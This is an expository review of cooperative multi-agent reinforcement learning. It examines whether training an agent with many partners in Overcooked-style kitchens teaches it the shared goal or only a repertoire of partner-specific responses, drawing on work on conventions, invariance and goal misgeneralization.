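# Does training with many partners make an agent learn the shared goal?

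## Conventions, shortcuts and learned goals in cooperative training

In cooperative reinforcement learning, two or more artificial agents learn by trial and error to earn a reward they all receive. Agents trained together this way can become very good at working with one another but still do badly with a new partner.

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with an example from a small simulated kitchen. A person stands near the plates and a finished soup, while an artificial agent stands at a second pot that still needs onions. The quickest plan is for the person to fetch an onion while the agent plates the soup and delivers it, but the person is clearly going for a plate. An agent that expects every partner to follow the quickest plan also goes for a plate, and the second pot stays unfilled.

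The same agent would have looked like a good cook beside the partner it trained with. It may have learned to get soup to the serving counter but guessed wrong about who does which job. Or it may have learned only a set of moves that produced soup as long as that partner made the matching moves. Its score with the training partner would be the same in either case. One proposed remedy is to train the agent with many partners whose habits differ. The reasoning is that moves that depend on one partner's habits would stop earning reward, leaving the agent to learn the outcome that is rewarded with all of them. Judging this proposal requires knowing what counts as a habit and what counts as having learned a goal.

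### The game and its score

Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, reserve the word "cooperative" for settings where all agents share one reward function, as opposed to competitive settings, where one side's gain is the other's loss, and mixed ones. With two players this is a two-player cooperative Markov game, which Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, define by a set of states, a set of actions open to both players, a transition rule *T* that gives the probability of the next state from the current state and the two actions, a reward function *R*, a distribution ρ₀ over starting states, and a horizon *H*, the number of the last time step. A policy, written π, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. When an agent with policy π_c plays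 with a partner whose policy is π_p, the pair's expected return is

$$J(\pi_c,\pi_p)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H} R(s_t,a_t^c,a_t^p)\right]$$

Here *s_t* is the state at time step *t*, and *a_t^c* and *a_t^p* are the actions that the agent and its partner take at that step. The sum is the total reward over one game. The symbol 𝔼 stands for the average over the possible starting states, the transitions, and any randomness in the two policies.

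*R* does not depend on the partner's identity. Replacing π_p with another policy will usually change *J*, but the outcome that earns reward, which is the shared goal, stays the same. This goal is a property of the game, and the formula does not guarantee that a policy with a high *J* pursues it in any wider sense.

For the agent, the partner is part of the surroundings. Suppose the partner acts on the current state alone. Then the agent faces a one-player world with the transition rule

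$$T_{\pi_p}(s'\mid s,a^c)=\sum_{a^p}\pi_p(a^p\mid s)\,T(s'\mid s,a^c,a^p)$$

where *s′* is the next state. Carroll and colleagues use exactly this step when they build a model of a human player into the kitchen and train an agent on the result as if it were alone. A new partner therefore amounts to a new environment, which is one reason why the effects of varied partners and of varied environments are hard to pull apart.

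Most of the experiments use Overcooked, which Carroll and colleagues adapted from a commercial video game. Two cooks on a small grid place three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and carry it to a serving area. Each delivery gives both cooks a reward of 20, and the aim is to deliver as many soups as possible before time runs out. Each cook has six actions: four moves, standing still, and an "interact" action whose effect depends on the tile in front. The five standard kitchens are Cramped Room, where the cooks easily collide; Forced Coordination, where neither can serve a soup without the other; Counter Circuit, where the efficient plan is to pass onions across a counter instead of carrying them round; Asymmetric Advantages; and Coordination Ring. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) point out in *OvercookedV2* that both cooks can see the whole kitchen,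 so neither has information that the other lacks. Zhang and colleagues count over 700 papers that use Overcooked to study play with strangers, nearly all of them concerned with covering the range of possible partners.

### Why self-play settles on an arbitrary convention

The easiest training partner to obtain is a copy of the agent itself. In self-play, one policy controls both cooks, and training searches for the policy π that maximizes *J*(π, π). Self-play has produced superhuman players of chess, Go and poker, but these are purely competitive two-player games, where a policy tuned to strong opponents does no worse against a weak one. Carroll and colleagues use two toy games to show how cooperation differs. In the competitive game, the agent plans for the worst case and expects 3 points, but gets 7 because its opponent blunders. In the cooperative game, it expects 8 because it assumes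 its partner will choose well, and when the partner blunders, both get 1.

Two players can also fail together without either making a blunder. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses a game with ten levers. Two players each pull one lever without consulting. If they pull the same lever they earn 1 point, and otherwise nothing. If the partner pulls lever *k* with probability *p_k*, pulling lever *k* earns *p_k* points on average. At the start of training all ten probabilities are near one tenth, but chance will give some lever a slight lead. Pulling that lever earns slightly more on average than pulling any other, so training makes the agent more likely to pull it. Because the partner is a copy of the agent, it also becomes more likely to pull that lever, which increases the lead further. This continues until both always pull the same lever and earn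 the maximum.

Learning stops at that point, because either side would earn 0 instead of 1 if it alone tried another lever. This is a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no player can gain by changing alone. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) center their account of self-play on this in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*. In a competitive game, each side is rewarded for exploiting the other's current play, which keeps generating new situations to learn from, but in a cooperative game, neither side has a reason to explore other equilibria once they reach a good one. A second training run that starts from different random numbers goes through the same process and has a nine in ten chance of ending on a different lever.

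The habit that each pair of players ends up with is a convention. The term comes from the philosopher David Lewis, whose 1969 book still frames the discussion, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007). The stock example is the side of the road on which a country drives. Left and right work equally well, provided everyone makes the same choice. In cooperative training, a convention is likewise one of several equally good ways to divide or time a task, such as "you fill the pots, I plate the soup", and it works only if both sides follow it. Lewis had groups in mind, but *Convention for One Thought* (2026) extends the idea to a single person who coordinates with past and future selves. Self-play is close to that case because the whole group consists of copies of one policy.

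Much of what an agent learns comes from the rules of the task rather than from convention. Shih, Sawhney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, separate rule-dependent behaviour, which the task would force on any pair of partners, from convention-dependent behaviour, which another pair might have settled differently. Their example is again a choice of levers, in two contexts. In the first, only one lever has a prize, so any two sensible partners will pull it. In the second, two levers have prizes, and which one a pair pulls depends on the pair's history. Similarly, the rules of Overcooked require three onions for a soup but leave the cooks to settle who fetches them.

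Partner-specific shortcuts are a wider category that includes any behaviour that earns reward with the training partner but relies on that partner's habits. A convention becomes a shortcut when the agent can't drop it for a partner who follows the opposite one. Other shortcuts, unlike conventions, aren't good solutions to the task. For instance, an agent might walk into a narrow passage at a fixed moment without looking, because its training partner has always left by then. This fails when a partner takes longer to leave.

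### Testing with strangers, and training with many partners

Cross-play is the usual test for such habits. Researchers run the same training procedure several times, pair agents π and π′ from separate runs, and compare the pair's score, *J*(π, π′), with the score π gets when paired with itself, *J*(π, π). In *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) give the example of robots that must swerve to avoid each other. Each run of self-play settles on left or right at random, so robots from different runs crash half the time.

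Gessler and colleagues list possible causes of a drop in score from self-play to cross-play. Training may have stopped at a poor policy. The policies may be good but brittle, so that a small difference in a partner's route or timing leads to states the agent has never seen. Or the two agents may have learned conflicting conventions, as with the swerving robots. In each case the agent could still be trying to get soup served, in any sense of "trying", and a low cross-play score alone doesn't identify which cause is responsible.

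Zero-shot coordination means cooperating with an unfamiliar partner without further training. Hu and colleagues introduced the term for a narrower case, in which independent designers can agree on a learning algorithm but not on the policies it produces, and every agent has been prepared to meet unfamiliar partners. Later work often also applies the term to cooperation with humans, who have made no such agreement.

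To prepare an agent for strangers, one can train it against a partner population, a set of policies *P* from which each game draws a partner. Training then looks for the π_c that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_p\sim P}\left[J(\pi_c,\pi_p)\right]$$

that is, the expected return averaged over the population. How to build *P* is a research field of its own. In the version of Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, the partners come from separate self-play runs and stay frozen while the new agent learns. The freezing matters. A partner that was still learning could drift towards the agent's habits, and the pair would be back at a private convention. With frozen partners all the adapting falls to the agent.

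Even so, a population doesn't always make adaptation possible. Hu and colleagues also consider a version of the lever game in which one of the ten levers gives a reward of 0.9 instead of 1. Self-play never settles on that lever, because the other nine give more. Treutlein and colleagues observe that an agent trained against a population of self-play partners would therefore pick at random among the nine better levers, which succeeds one time in nine. Two agents designed for meeting strangers would both choose the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that stands out, and would succeed every time. The population-trained agent has met every convention but can't tell which one its partner follows, because it must choose before it sees anything. Adapting is easier in Overcooked, where a cook can watch where the other cook is going.

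### What it would mean to have learned the goal

Research on cooperation with strangers mostly assumes that the agent already has the shared goal. Du and colleagues describe the pure common-interest case as one where an agent is already aligned with strangers on the goal and only has to coordinate with them. This is true of the reward function, but may not be true of the trained policy. Separate research on goal misgeneralization studies agents that were trained on a correct reward but competently pursue something else once their situation changes.

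Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first formal definition. They call the training reward *R* the intended objective, and the reward *R′* that an agent appears to optimise in a new environment its behavioural objective. To decide whether an agent is optimising anything, they compare two explanations of its trajectory τ, the record of what it did:

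$$p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_{R}p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\mathrm{agt}}(R),\qquad p_{\mathrm{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_{d}p_{\mathrm{dev}}(\tau\mid d)\,\eta_{\mathrm{dev}}(d)$$

The first expression, *p*_agt, is the probability of the trajectory if it came from an optimiser of some reward function, averaged over possible reward functions with prior weights η_agt. The second, *p*_dev, is its probability if it came from a "device", a policy *d* that maps inputs to actions without an objective, averaged over such policies with prior weights. Goal misgeneralization occurs when test reward is low and *p*_agt exceeds *p*_dev on average, meaning that the behaviour is goal-directed but earns little of the intended reward.

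The second definition, from *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), also covers systems that don't learn by reinforcement. Under this definition, a model is capable of a task in some setting if a little tuning is enough to make it do the task well there. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it already performs the corresponding task well without any tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a model is capable of the intended goal in the test setting, but its behaviour there is inconsistent with that goal and consistent with another. Several goals can be consistent with the same training behaviour, so a model can learn the wrong one without anyone noticing during training.

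Both definitions exclude capability failure, where behaviour in the new situation is incompetent or incoherent, as when an agent gets stuck in a corner because someone has turned its view upside down. An agent may be showing goal misgeneralization if it skilfully follows a partner who now leads it to penalties, or if it runs past the coin it was rewarded for collecting and continues to the end of the level.

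The two definitions of goal misgeneralization can disagree when an agent's partner changes. For example, a cook might train with a partner who does all the plating, and so never learn to handle a dish. If a new partner doesn't plate either, the cook keeps filling pots efficiently while finished soup goes unserved. This may well count as goal misgeneralization under Langosco and colleagues' definition, since the behaviour looks directed at full pots and reward is low. Shah and colleagues would first ask whether a little tuning could get the cook to plate and serve. If it couldn't, they would class the case as a capability failure. The second test seems better for agents that meet strangers, because missing skills are common after training with a single partner and are weak evidence of a wrong goal.

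Neither definition requires the agent to represent a goal internally. Langosco and colleagues work from trajectories alone, and Shah and colleagues say explicitly that a model needs no internal representation of a goal and no desire to pursue it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) also uses behavioural wording, describing policies that "behave as if in pursuit of the proxy goal".

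In behavioural terms, an agent has learned the shared goal to the extent that it keeps working towards the rewarded outcome when a rival goal that fitted its training equally well would call for different actions. A good score with new partners can't establish this. If the cook who fills pots is given a hundred new partners who all plate promptly, soup will be served on time whether the cook is aiming for full pots or served soup. A partner who doesn't plate would reveal which goal the cook is pursuing, provided the cook knows how to plate. A cook who picks up the waiting soup, heads for the counter and collides with a new partner in the passage earns nothing, but the attempt suggests that it has learned the right goal.

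## The case that many partners force an agent to learn the common goal

A cook that has only ever worked with one partner has nothing in its training to separate the partner's habits from the recipe, because both are the same in every game. If the partner changes from game to game, the habits change while the recipe stays the same, and behaviour that relies on a particular habit starts to earn less reward. This suggests an argument that partner diversity is a form of implicit goal alignment, meaning that the agent comes to pursue the intended goal because of its training conditions, without anyone adding an alignment objective. In its strongest form, the argument has five premises.

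1. The reward is the same in every pairing. A served soup earns 20 whoever the partner is.
2. Conventions differ between partners. Some leave the plating to the agent, and others do it themselves.
3. An agent that sticks to one convention therefore loses reward with every partner who follows a conflicting one.
4. Behaviour that pays with every partner can't depend on the habits of any one of them, so it must depend on the task.
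5. Training makes behaviour more common when it earns more reward, so behaviour that pays with every partner displaces behaviour that pays with only some.

The conclusion is that an agent that trains with enough different partners will end up working towards the outcome the reward pays for.

The reward stays the same across pairings by the definition of a cooperative game, but whether conventions differ depends on the population. Separate self-play runs often settle on different conventions, as in the lever game, but Strouse and colleagues note that partners who train with one another tend to end up playing alike. Zhang and colleagues compared the self-play agents in their partner population in one situation in Counter Circuit, where a cook holds an onion just below the right-hand pot and faces left. Some agents preferred to move left and others to turn to the pot. That is a single illustrative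 scenario, and the argument also needs the different habits to clash, which they don't when two cooks favour different routes round a wide kitchen.

### A kitchen with two partners

A small game shows how much reward is at stake. A soup needs an onion and a plate. The agent and its partner each bring one item, and the pair earns 1 if both items arrive and 0 otherwise. Partner A always brings the onion, and partner B always brings the plate. The partner moves first, and the agent sees what is on the counter before choosing. B makes up a share *p* of the partner population, and A makes up the rest.

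An agent that trains with A alone can settle on "always bring the plate". This is a partner-specific shortcut. It earns 1 with A but 0 with B, because the counter then holds two plates and no onion. "Bring what is missing" earns 1 with both. The average rewards over the population are

$$\underbrace{(1-p)\cdot 1+p\cdot 0}_{\text{always bring the plate}}=1-p,\qquad \underbrace{(1-p)\cdot 1+p\cdot 1}_{\text{bring what is missing}}=1$$

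Checking the counter earns *p* more per game, on average, than following the shortcut. Training can only act on differences in reward, so *p* measures the pressure against the shortcut. If the agent follows the shortcut in a fraction *q* of its games and checks the counter in the rest, it earns 1 − *pq* on average, so reducing *q* raises its average reward by *p* times the reduction.

At *p* = 0 the two policies earn the same, so there is no pressure to abandon the shortcut. At *p* = 0.02 the shortcut earns 0.02 less, or one soup in fifty. The agent would often play for a long time before seeing the shortcut fail, since a run of 50 games has a 36% chance of including none with B. At *p* = 0.5 the shortcut loses half the soups.

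Raising *p* further doesn't help. At *p* = 0.98, "always bring the plate" earns almost nothing, but "always bring the onion" earns 0.98. The best fixed habit earns whichever is larger, *p* or 1 − *p*, so the pressure against fixed habits is greatest when A and B are equally common. A large population in which nearly everyone follows the same convention therefore puts very little pressure on an agent to give up fixed habits.

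The agent also has to be able to see the counter before it chooses. If both cooks had to choose at the same moment, the agent's best choice would be to bring the item that is more often missing, and a more balanced population would only lower its score. The lever game has the same problem.

When the counter is visible, the game supports the argument. The rule "bring what is missing" doesn't refer to A or B, and it would also work with a partner who alternates between the two items. But an agent could also earn 1 with both partners by recognising each and playing a stored response. Even an agent that follows "bring what is missing" could be aiming to fill whatever role its partner leaves open.

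### Why a stable link to reward is a better guide

In this kitchen, bringing a plate earns reward with partner A but not with partner B, while bringing the missing item earns reward with both. More generally, features whose link to reward stays the same across training conditions are a better basis for behaviour than features whose link changes. This idea comes from work on prediction, where it is called invariance.

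Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, give the example of a program that learns to tell cows from camels in photographs. Most of the cows are in green pastures and most of the camels are in deserts, so the program can do well by sorting landscapes, but then it fails on a cow on a beach. Suppose the photographs come in two batches, with 80% of the cows on grass in one and 90% in the other. The link between cows and grass differs between the batches, which is a sign that grass is an unreliable cue, while the shape of a cow is equally informative in both.

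Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, had earlier turned the idea into a statistical method. They consider a target *Y*, a set of possible predictors *X*, and several settings *e* in which someone collects data. If *S*\* is the set of direct causes of *Y*, they assume that

$$Y^e=g\left(X^e_{S^*},\varepsilon^e\right)$$

with the same function *g* and the same distribution of the noise ε in every setting, and with the noise independent of those causes. The predictors themselves can vary freely between settings. The method tests different sets of predictors, keeps each set whose relation to *Y* is the same in all settings, and trusts only the predictors that appear in every set it keeps. It requires that no setting interferes with *Y* except through its causes. Applied to partners, this means that a new partner may change what is on the counter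 but not what counts as soup, which the shared reward guarantees.

Choosing actions takes more care than making predictions. Sonar, Pacelli and Majumdar (2020), in *Invariant Policy Optimization*, train a simulated robot to fetch a key, open a door and walk to a goal, with keys that are red or green in training. They look for a representation Φ of the robot's observations, and a rule π for choosing actions from that representation, such that π is the best rule available in every training domain *d* at once:

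$$\max_{\Phi,\pi}\sum_d R^d(\pi\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \pi\in\arg\max_{\bar\pi}R^d(\bar\pi\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } d$$

Here *R^d* is the expected reward in domain *d*. If the domains vary enough, the colour of the key should drop out of Φ, since it doesn't affect where the robot should go.

Sonar and colleagues require that the training domains differ only in ways that leave the best actions unchanged. Changing the colour of a key satisfies this, but replacing A with B doesn't, because the agent should then bring an onion instead of a plate. If Φ records what is missing from the counter, "bring the missing item" is the best rule with either partner, but without that information no single rule is best with both. Varied partners can therefore teach an invariant rule only if the agent can observe whatever the rule depends on.

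### What the invariance argument assumes

*Invariant Policy Learning* (2021) supports the claim that acting on stable features is safer. In a simulation with 10,000 observations from several training environments, there was a limit to how much worse a policy that used only a stable feature could do than the best policy in a new environment, but no limit for a policy that also used an unstable feature. However, the researchers knew in advance which feature was stable. In population training, the agent has to discover this through reward and may fail to do so.

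One obstacle is that ordinary training maximises average reward, and the rule with the best average needn't be the stable one. In an example from Arjovsky and colleagues, *X*₁ causes *Y*, and *Y* causes *X*₂. The best prediction of *Y* from *X*₁ alone uses a coefficient of 1 in every environment. The best prediction from both variables gives *X*₂ a weight of σ²/(σ² + 1), where σ² is a noise level that varies between environments. The weight is 0.91 and 0.95 at the training noise levels of 10 and 20. A learner that pools the data will therefore rely mostly on *X*₂, and its predictions can be badly wrong in an environment where something other than *Y* determines *X*₂. Training on the worst environment instead of the average doesn't solve the problem, because Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, it amounts to minimising a weighted average of the errors across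 environments.

The same thing can happen in the soup game. Suppose the agent misreads the counter one time in ten. "Bring what seems to be missing" then earns 0.9 with either partner, while "always bring the plate" earns 1 − *p* on average. The shortcut has the higher average whenever *p*, B's share, is below 0.1. At *p* = 0.02 it earns 0.98 on average, so training would favour it even though the population includes both conventions.

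Sonar and colleagues observed a similar failure in a robot trained by a standard method with red and green keys. It did well with those colours but significantly worse with new ones, even though colour never affected the reward. Their own method, which looks for a rule that is best in every domain, generalised significantly better. Two colours are not much variation, but the comparison is evidence that variation alone is not enough.

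Partners' habits also have to vary enough for training to expose an agent's reliance on them. Peters and colleagues point out that if all the environments are identical, many different sets of predictors can pass their test. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) likewise notes that invariant risk minimization can fail when the training environments are too similar to identify the right invariances. Experimenters can create this variation, as in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), where the training sets for a text classifier differ in the strength of the misleading correlations. In a partner population, training doesn't expose reliance on a habit that every partner shares. If A and B both leave a narrow passage as soon as they have delivered their item, an agent can rely on this without doing worse in training, however much A and B differ in other ways.

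Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, work out how many environments are enough in a simple case. Their classifier's input includes some features whose relation to the correct label is fixed and others whose relation varies by environment. In the linear case, with unlimited data from each environment, the invariance method finds the right classifier if there are more environments than varying features. Otherwise it relies on the varying features, and a classifier that uses only those can even do better in training than the right one. If partners are the environments and their habits are the varying features, a population would need more partners than there are habits to rule out.

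That exact count is unlikely to apply to a neural network playing Overcooked. For the non-linear case, which is closer to this setting, Rosenfeld and colleagues show that the method can fail unless the training environments roughly cover the possible test conditions. This favours the rival account, that varied partners help by exposing the agent to more states. Rosenfeld and colleagues also assume that the learner knows which environment each example comes from, but an agent in population training may not know which partner it is playing with.

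Even a perfectly stable relation might not identify the goal. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* also shows that when several predictors are invariant, the one that does best in training may do badly elsewhere. The cook in the earlier example, whose partners all plate promptly, could rely on full pots to predict reward, because that link would be as stable as the one between served soup and reward.

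### An agent built to separate rules from conventions

Shih and colleagues come closest to showing that playing with many partners can teach an agent what the task itself requires. They reason that if many partners take the same action in some situation, the rules probably demand it, and a new partner will probably take it too. Where partners differ, the choice is more likely a convention. In their model, each partner judges its possible actions by how valuable they would be if the agent responded as well as possible. When two actions are equally valuable, different partners may choose differently.

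The agent stores the two kinds of knowledge in separate parts of a neural network. It has one task module, *g^t*, for all partners, and a separate partner module, *g_i^p*, for each partner *i*. The task module takes the state *s* and produces a probability for each action, together with a summary *z*. The partner module receives only *z* and produces its own probabilities. The agent's policy with partner *i* is proportional to the product:

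$$\pi_i(a\mid s)=\frac{1}{Z_i}\,g^t(a\mid s)\,g_i^p(a\mid z)$$

where *Z_i* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Take a version of the soup game in which both cooks choose at the same moment, but the agent knows who its partner is. The task module could give the onion and the plate a probability of one half each and give none to standing still. The module for A would then select the plate.

Reward alone doesn't enforce this division of labour. A Stanford AI Lab blog post about the work explains that the task module could be uninformative and leave all the hard work to the partner modules. Shih and colleagues therefore add a penalty,

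$$D(s)=\sum_a\left|\,g^t(a\mid s)-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\pi_i(a\mid s)\right|$$

which pulls the task module's output towards the average of the agent's policies with its *n* partners. They call this average the marginal best response. A weight λ controls the strength of the penalty.

Their theoretical claim is that the marginal best response is a sufficient statistic for the distribution of best responses across partners, meaning that it fully determines how likely a newly drawn partner is to call for each response. The proof assumes that the agent's best response to any partner action is a single definite action. Each partner then calls for exactly one action in a given state, so the average probability of an action equals the share of partners who call for it. In the soup game, a marginal of 0.98 for the plate means that 98% of partners leave the plate to the agent. Without this assumption,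 the average loses information, because a population in which half the partners call for a plate and half for an onion has the same marginal as one in which every partner calls for a coin toss between the two.

The framework also assumes that new partners come from the same distribution as the training partners, that the agent knows which task and which partner it has, and that a partner's choice in one state reveals nothing about its choices in other states. The last assumption is doubtful for people, since someone who plates the first soup will probably plate the next.

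A larger problem for the goal-learning argument is that the marginal consists of action frequencies, which depend on the population. With B at 2%, the task module would learn 0.98 for the plate and 0.02 for the onion, but with B at 50% it would learn 0.5 for each, even though the recipe is the same. The "rule-dependent" part of the network therefore also reflects how popular each convention is, and it doesn't specify an outcome to aim for.

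Shih and colleagues tested the design on three games. In a lever game with four contexts and eight levers, some contexts had one good lever and others had two. In a block game, two players had six turns to reproduce a pattern of one red and one blue block that only one of them could see, and earned 10 points for each correct block. The third was a small version of the cooperative card game Hanabi, with one colour and a top score of 5. The agent trained with 3 to 10 partners, depending on the game and on whether the partners came from self-play or followed conventions the researchers wrote by hand.

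When the agent met a new partner, it kept its task module, started a new partner module and continued training both. These tests therefore measured how quickly it adapted, not zero-shot coordination. The version with the penalty generally did better than a single network that learned from all the partners together, a modular network without the penalty, and First-Order MAML, a method that trains networks to adapt quickly.

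Another test kept the partners but changed the task. The agent trained its task module on the new task with half of its old partners, then played with the other half without further training. In the lever and block games, it did better than the modular network without the penalty.

The researchers also measured how far the task module's output was from the true marginal in these two games, assuming that partners choose evenly among equally good actions. A λ of 0.5 brought the output closest. Even with λ at zero, their network was closer than the baselines they could measure, which they attribute to its architecture. The single shared network, which is the most similar to ordinary population training, also trained with varied partners, but its output was further from the true marginal. The experiments therefore don't show that partner variation alone produces the separation, which is built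 into the agent through its modules and its knowledge of partner identity. Testing whether it does would require changing the number of partners while keeping an ordinary network.

Shih and colleagues also studied 23 pairs of people, and the results support the distinction between rules and conventions more directly. The partners sat in separate rooms and saw each other's choice of lever only after each try. They had five tries at each of three contexts before moving on to three new ones. When a new context had the same two good levers as an earlier one, 22 pairs matched on a good lever at the first try, compared with 13 when they first encountered those levers. Only 11 pairs did so when the two good levers were a new combination. People evidently carried a convention over to a new task with the same partner.

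### What researchers claim for partner diversity

Researchers who train agents with populations of partners claim that the agents play better with strangers. Strouse and colleagues, who introduced Fictitious Co-Play, write that their agents learn "a general policy across a range of strategies and skills". Jha and colleagues describe the same method more narrowly, as learning to adapt to different strategies within a single level. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) proposes that training on more diverse conventions will improve generalisation to new partners, and measures this by the reward the agent earns with them.

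More recent claims are similar in scope. *PopGen* (2026) describes a system that generates partner behaviours as text and turns them into working agents. It reports better worst-case performance with new partners, but says a human study is still needed to confirm that the benefit extends to people. Zhang and colleagues add new environments, but their claim is still about coordination. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) notes that methods for training with diverse partners typically keep the same task in training and deployment, and that their designers don't intend the policies to transfer to other tasks.

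Shih and colleagues claim that separating rules from conventions helps agents adapt. Invariance researchers claim that stable features generalise better, but they study predictors and single agents. The goal-alignment argument combines these ideas, though no one appears to have claimed outright in published work that partner diversity gives an agent the intended goal. Population researchers have little reason to claim this, because they treat the goal as given. A cook with the "general policy" that Strouse and colleagues describe could be keeping track of what the soup needs, or could have learned a separate response for each kind of partner.

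## The case that many partners teach a repertoire or wider coverage instead

In the onion-and-plate game, an agent that brings whatever is missing from the counter earns 1 with both partners. An agent could earn just as much with a repertoire, which is a set of stored responses to particular partners. It would work out which partner it has, then bring a plate for A or an onion for B. This differs from the general rule if the agent recognises its partners by something other than the item they bring. For example, A might always enter the kitchen by the left door and B by the right.

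Training with a mixed population gives the agent a reason to abandon "always bring the plate", but either policy would replace it equally well. Both choose the same item in every training game and earn 1 however common B is. Changing the balance between A and B, or training longer with them, therefore won't create a difference in reward.

A new partner can distinguish the two agents. Suppose C enters by the left door and brings a plate. The repertoire agent mistakes C for A, brings a second plate and scores 0, while the agent that checks the counter scores 1. With a partner who uses the left door and alternates between the two items, the repertoire agent averages 0.5 per game and the other agent still scores 1.

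### The cost of a longer list

One argument against a repertoire is that the list of responses has to grow with the population. If a recipe has *k* jobs and each partner always does its own fixed set of jobs and leaves the rest, there are 2^*k* ways to split the work. A complete repertoire needs a response for each split, whereas "do whatever is still undone" needs only one check per job. With two jobs, that is four responses compared with two checks, and with ten jobs it is 1,024 compared with ten.

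However, storing more responses doesn't reduce the agent's reward, so a network that stores 1,024 responses gets as much reward as one that makes ten checks. Which one training produces depends on the learner's bias towards simple solutions, meaning how readily its architecture and training method arrive at a compact rule before a long list. Adding partners favours the rule if this bias is strong, but may only lengthen the list if the bias is weak and the network has spare capacity. The goal-learning argument therefore needs a strong bias as an extra assumption, because none of its five premises provides one.

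The list also grows with the number of different conventions, which can be far smaller than the number of partners. If a thousand cooks follow five conventions between them, the agent needs only five responses.

In *ConventionPlay*, Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026) aim to train agents that use the conventions in a population, whereas some other methods try to avoid arbitrary conventions. They begin with 30 or 40 self-play agents, each fixed on one convention, in games with five to eight conventions. They measure how well every pair plays together, group agents that get similar results with the same partners, and treat each group as a convention. They then train a second set of partners, each with agents from only some of the groups, so that these partners can follow several conventions but not all. The final agent trains with both the self-play agents and the second set of partners.

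This agent has a memory of the game so far. During training, the network that estimates its future reward must also predict which partner is present. This training encourages the agent to tell partners apart, but only indirectly, because a separate network chooses the actions.

The researchers tested ConventionPlay in three games. In the first, two players try to pick the same one of eight actions over 20 rounds. In the second, players try to meet at one of six landmarks, and in the third they build an object together by one of five production routes. When the conventions had different rewards, the researchers report that the ConventionPlay agent scored 10 to 50% higher than agents from other methods with partners who could adapt, and 0 to 5% lower with partners fixed on one convention. The loss was sometimes larger. In one version of the production game, the best rival method scored 81 out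 of 100 with fixed partners, while the better of the two ConventionPlay variants scored 74.

Both the gain and the loss come from probing. When the partner was fixed on the convention with the lowest reward, most other agents adopted that convention within one to three rounds, while the ConventionPlay agent spent three to six rounds trying to move the partner to a better one. The agent is doing more than looking up a response, because the reward for each convention affects what it tries. But training also rewarded this probing, and the agent probed among conventions that were already in the population.

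The action-matching game also shows how little a score can reveal about what an agent has learned. When all eight conventions paid the same, an agent trained by Fictitious Co-Play, the population method of Strouse and colleagues, scored 95.2% of the maximum with fixed partners. An agent that guesses in the first round and copies its partner from then on would average

$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{8}+19}{20}\approx 95.6\%$$

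An agent that identifies the partner from its first move and consults a list of eight responses would average the same.

In another experiment, Sriraman and colleagues built a version of the game with four equally good conventions, some much easier to find because more actions were compatible with them. Self-play mostly found the easy ones, so the partner population was badly skewed. When agents were tested with partners spread evenly over the four, giving each convention equal weight in training raised the agent's return by up to 40%. Copying the partner's last action should work however rare a convention was in training, so an agent that had learned to copy would have gained little from the rebalancing. The gain weakly suggests that the agent trained on the skewed population had instead learned responses to the common conventions and learned the rare ones poorly.

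### One policy for everyone

A repertoire requires the agent to at least tell its partners apart. Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* that ordinary population training often doesn't teach this. They say a single policy trained against a whole population may settle on a static way of playing that does reasonably well with everyone. To adapt to each partner, the agent would have to learn several strategies and remember what the partner has done. A static policy is easier to learn, and once training has found one, small changes to it don't improve the average score.

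They illustrate this with a 16-round signalling game. In each round Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four letters. Bob sees the letter and guesses the number, for 1 point if he is right and −1 if he is wrong. Either player can also bail out, which earns 0. Bob learns the number after each round. Each pair that trains together develops a private code, and there are 24 ways to match four letters to four numbers.

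If all 24 codes are equally common, a letter is no use to a Bob with no memory. Guessing earns him 1/4 − 3/4 = −0.5 points a round on average, so his best fixed policy is to bail out every time. A Bob with memory could bail out the first time he sees each letter, note the number and guess correctly after that. This method works with every code and would earn him about 12 of the 16 points.

Ni and colleagues trained single Bobs against different-sized pools of Alices. With a small pool, the single Bob did about as well as their own method, but with larger pools it fell behind and, by their account, became static. So in this game, a larger pool apparently didn't make Bob more likely to learn the rule "remember what each letter meant", as it should have if adding partners favoured general rules.

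Their remedy is to build the repertoire by hand. They measure how similar two pairs of agents, A and B, are by how well their members play when swapped. If *J*_AB is the score when the first member of pair A plays with the second member of pair B, and likewise for the other combinations, then

$$\text{similarity}=\frac{J_{AB}+J_{BA}}{J_{AA}+J_{BB}}$$

A value near 1 means that swapping partners lowers performance only slightly. An algorithm sorts the population into clusters of similar pairs, and the researchers train a specialist policy for each cluster. They also train one network for each cluster and one for the whole population to predict a partner's next task, such as picking up an onion or delivering a dish. At every time step of play, the agent finds the cluster whose network's predictions are closest to those of the general network and follows that cluster's specialist policy.

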